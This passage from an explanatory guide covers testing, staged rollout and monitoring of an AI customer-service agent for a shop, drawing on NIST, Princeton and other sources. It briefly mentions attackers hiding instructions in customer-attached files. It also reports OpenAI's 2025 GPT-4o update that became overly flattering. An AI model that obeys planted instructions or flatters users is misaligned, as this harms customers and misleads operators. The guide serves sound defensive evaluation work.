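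Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's practices and requests additions based on over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. The table compares the three sets of requests, using Princeton's description of the draft.

| | Abbas and colleagues | NIST's draft | Princeton University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Tokens, computing, memory, delay, and dollars where available; reviews and retries | Controlling what the test itself costs | How much resource use varies between runs of the same task |
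| Safety | Types of error, and how often each severity class occurs | Focuses on capability; lists worst-case behaviour as an emerging practice | Compliance with set rules, and the severity of each violation |
| Repeated runs | Not in the set, which asks for a regression test after updates | A setting that trades cost against uncertainty | Several runs of every task, with the variation for each task |

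The draft's principle of cost control concerns the evaluator's budget. The International Network adopts the same principle and advises evaluators to choose a number of test items and trials that balances statistical power against cost. This advice helps the shop decide how many episodes to run, but for the agent's running cost the shop needs the list from Abbas and colleagues. The shop should also record the date of the prices, which the list leaves out.

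The most useful safety request for the shop is Princeton's, which asks NIST to treat the release of complete logs as a condition for meaningful safety evaluation. The request is based on a study in which a language model checked logs against rules, such as charging the correct amount and verifying the customer's identity. For each violation, the model had to quote the evidence and rate the severity. On a customer-service benchmark, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations across all the models tested, which success rates alone would not have revealed. The shop's logs contain customers' addresses, so it would have to remove these before publishing or let an auditor read the logs in private.

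The International Network's guidance covers less of the shop's problem. It excludes agent tests and attack tests, although the Network notes that many of the practices also apply to agents. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) introduced a draft method for designing assessments around an organisation's own goals, which is closer to what the shop needs than a standard benchmark.

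### How often to repeat a test

Princeton's researchers ran each task five times because agents with the same success rate can fail in different ways. Suppose two agents each succeed in 85% of episodes, but one always fails the same 15% of requests, while the other has a 15% chance of failing any request. Over five runs of each request, the first agent handles 85% of requests correctly every time, and the second only 44%. The shop could have staff handle the requests that the first agent always fails, but it could not predict where the second would fail.

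Repeated runs are less useful for the safety gate because repeats of the same request are not independent. Running the 1,000 test requests five times with E would cost $650 but give less information than 5,000 separate requests. The shop could instead run the 1,000 requests once and repeat only the 200 requests in its risk test. Five runs of those 200 would cost at most about $340, even if the router sent them all to the large model. Some of the repeats should use different wording, because a Princeton study found that agents often handle tool failures but make mistakes when someone rephrases an instruction.

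### What can undo a sound choice

| Change | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| Price | Recalculate cost from the stored token counts |
| Model update | Run a fixed regression set at once, then repeat the cost, success, harm and attack tests |
| New tool | Test the harmful actions it makes possible, repeat the attack tests, and count tokens again |
| Different traffic | Reweight the results for each type of request, and test any new types |
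| New attack | Repeat the attack tests and recalculate the total harm rate |

A price change alone doesn't require a new safety test. Suppose the large model's provider cuts its price by 80%, as OpenAI once did with o3. If all of A's cost is for the model, A's cost falls to $0.06, and B, which adds $0.04 for the guard model, costs $0.10. B is then within the ceiling, and it passed the gate in the same series of tests as E. The shop can switch to B using its existing safety results, as long as the model and the traffic are unchanged. With staff time included, B would also be cheaper than E, at about $0.46 per request compared with about $0.53.

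An agent with a hard spending limit in dollars is an exception. If prices double, the agent reaches the limit after half as many tokens and may leave more refunds half finished. The shop can avoid this by setting the limit in tokens. Otherwise, whenever prices change, it has to adjust the limit or test the agent again.

A model update is harder to notice, because a provider can change what runs behind an unchanged name. Choosing a dated version of the model reduces the risk but does not remove it. In August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a version with a longer context. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic. Anthropic later acknowledged that its evaluations had not detected the decline in quality that users reported. A deployer whose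 agent had passed every test could have received worse answers without changing anything. The shop should therefore run part of its regression set every day, at different times.

Adding a tool creates new ways for the agent to do harm. If the shop lets its agent open files that customers attach, an attacker can hide instructions in a file, and the earlier attack tests don't cover this. The tool also raises the cost of episodes that never use it, because the harness sends the tool's description with every call. A 1,000-token description adds 20,000 input tokens to an episode that reaches the 20-call limit, though most of them may come from the cache.

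When only the mix of requests changes, the shop can reuse its results. In the earlier example, E did harm in 3 of 20 risky requests and 1 of 980 others, so the shop can multiply each rate by the new share of that kind of request and add the results. The first rate is uncertain because it comes from only 20 requests, which is another reason to run the risk test. A new product or language needs its own test episodes because the old results don't cover it.

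A new attack does not change the agent's cost or its rate of ordinary mistakes. But if the shop responds with a stricter prompt or another filter, the new configuration needs the full set of tests, including the test for over-refusal.

### A statistic for behavioural drift

After an update, the shop can run the old and new versions on the same requests and compare what each one did. Abbas and colleagues define behavioural drift as the probability that the type of outcome changes:

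*D = P(old outcome ≠ new outcome).*

For the shop's agent, the outcome types could be answering, refunding, refusing and handing over to staff. Suppose the shop runs both versions on 1,000 requests:

| Old outcome | New outcome | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Refunded | 9 |
| Refunded | Refused | 9 |
| Answered | Handed to staff | 12 |
| Any | Same as before | 970 |

Thirty outcomes changed, so *D* is 3%. Both versions issued the same number of refunds, so comparing totals would have missed the 18 changes that involved refunds. The shop can read 30 pairs of logs instead of 1,000, starting with the nine new refunds. A change may well be an improvement, so the shop should use *D* as a guide to what needs review, not as a pass mark.

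Some of the 30 changes may be random. In Liu and Han's repeated runs, an unchanged coding agent could succeed at a task once and fail it the next time. The shop should also run the old version twice. If those two runs differ on 25 requests, 30 changes are little evidence that the update had any effect.

The statistic also cannot detect a change in what the agent writes or does when the type of outcome stays the same, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. If the old version refunded the right customer and the new one refunds somebody else, both outcomes count as refunds. If the new version adds another customer's address to a reply, the reply still counts as an answer. Both harms the shop cares about could therefore become more frequent while *D* stayed at zero. Abbas and colleagues recommend scoring correctness as well, and the shop can also compare the amount and recipient of every refund.

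### Releasing the agent in stages

Even a careful test leaves out some of what happens in real use, so the shop should introduce E gradually.

1. **Run it beside the old system without letting it act.** E receives a copy of each real request. It can look up orders, but the harness records its refunds and replies without carrying them out. Staff then compare them with what the old system did.
2. **Give it a small share of the traffic.** The shop picks customers at random and has a person approve every refund at first.
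3. **Expand in steps.** Before each step, the shop fixes the results that would make it continue, stop or return to the old system.

The first stage exposes no customer to E's mistakes, but the shop pays for both systems. It also tests long conversations poorly, because the customer replies to the old system's message and never sees E's. The second stage solves that problem, but the approvals hide some of the harm, so the shop should count every refund that staff reject as one E would have made.

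A small share of traffic cannot confirm a low rate of harm. If E's true rate is 0.4%, 500 episodes contain two harmful ones on average, and the chance of seeing none is

*(1 − 0.004)⁵⁰⁰ = 13%.*

An agent at exactly 1% would also show two or fewer harmful episodes about 12% of the time. The stage can still catch a serious failure. Suppose the shop decides to stop if it finds six or more harmful episodes in 500:

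| True harm rate | Chance that the shop stops |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 2% |
| 1% | 38% |
| 2.4% | 98% |

The rule would almost certainly stop an agent as harmful as C and would seldom stop E, but it would let through most agents at the gate's limit, so the shop still needs its 1,000-episode test. With 100,000 episodes a year, a 5% share supplies about 14 a day, so the small stage's 500 episodes take about five weeks. A 20% share would take nine days but expose four times as many customers each day.

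A trial can also go well because it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI wrote afterwards that its offline tests had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before release. That case involved a chatbot, but the shop could make the same mistake with its agent. Customers would probably rate an agent highly if it refunded too easily, so the trial has to measure mistaken refunds as well as customer satisfaction.

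### An alarm for the deployed agent

Once E handles all the traffic, the shop can reverse the betting test from the previous section. The gambler again starts with $1 but now bets that the harm rate is above 1%. The balance doubles after each harmful episode and falls by about 1% after each harmless one. If the true rate is 1% or lower, the chance that the balance ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If E's harm rate rose to 2.4% at the start of the test, the balance would typically reach $20 after about 450 episodes, which is less than two days of traffic.

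This works only if someone checks the episodes. Complaints alone would undercount the harm, because many customers who receive a mistaken refund will not report it. Counting the judge's unconfirmed flags would overcount it, and a false-flag rate of 1% could be enough to set off the alarm. The shop should have a person confirm each flagged episode before it counts, and allow for harm the judge misses.

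After months of good results, the balance would be close to zero, so if harm suddenly rose, the balance would take much longer to reach $20. The shop can restart the test every month, though each restart adds a new chance of a false alarm. The shop should also keep the old system ready to run so that it can switch back while someone finds the cause.
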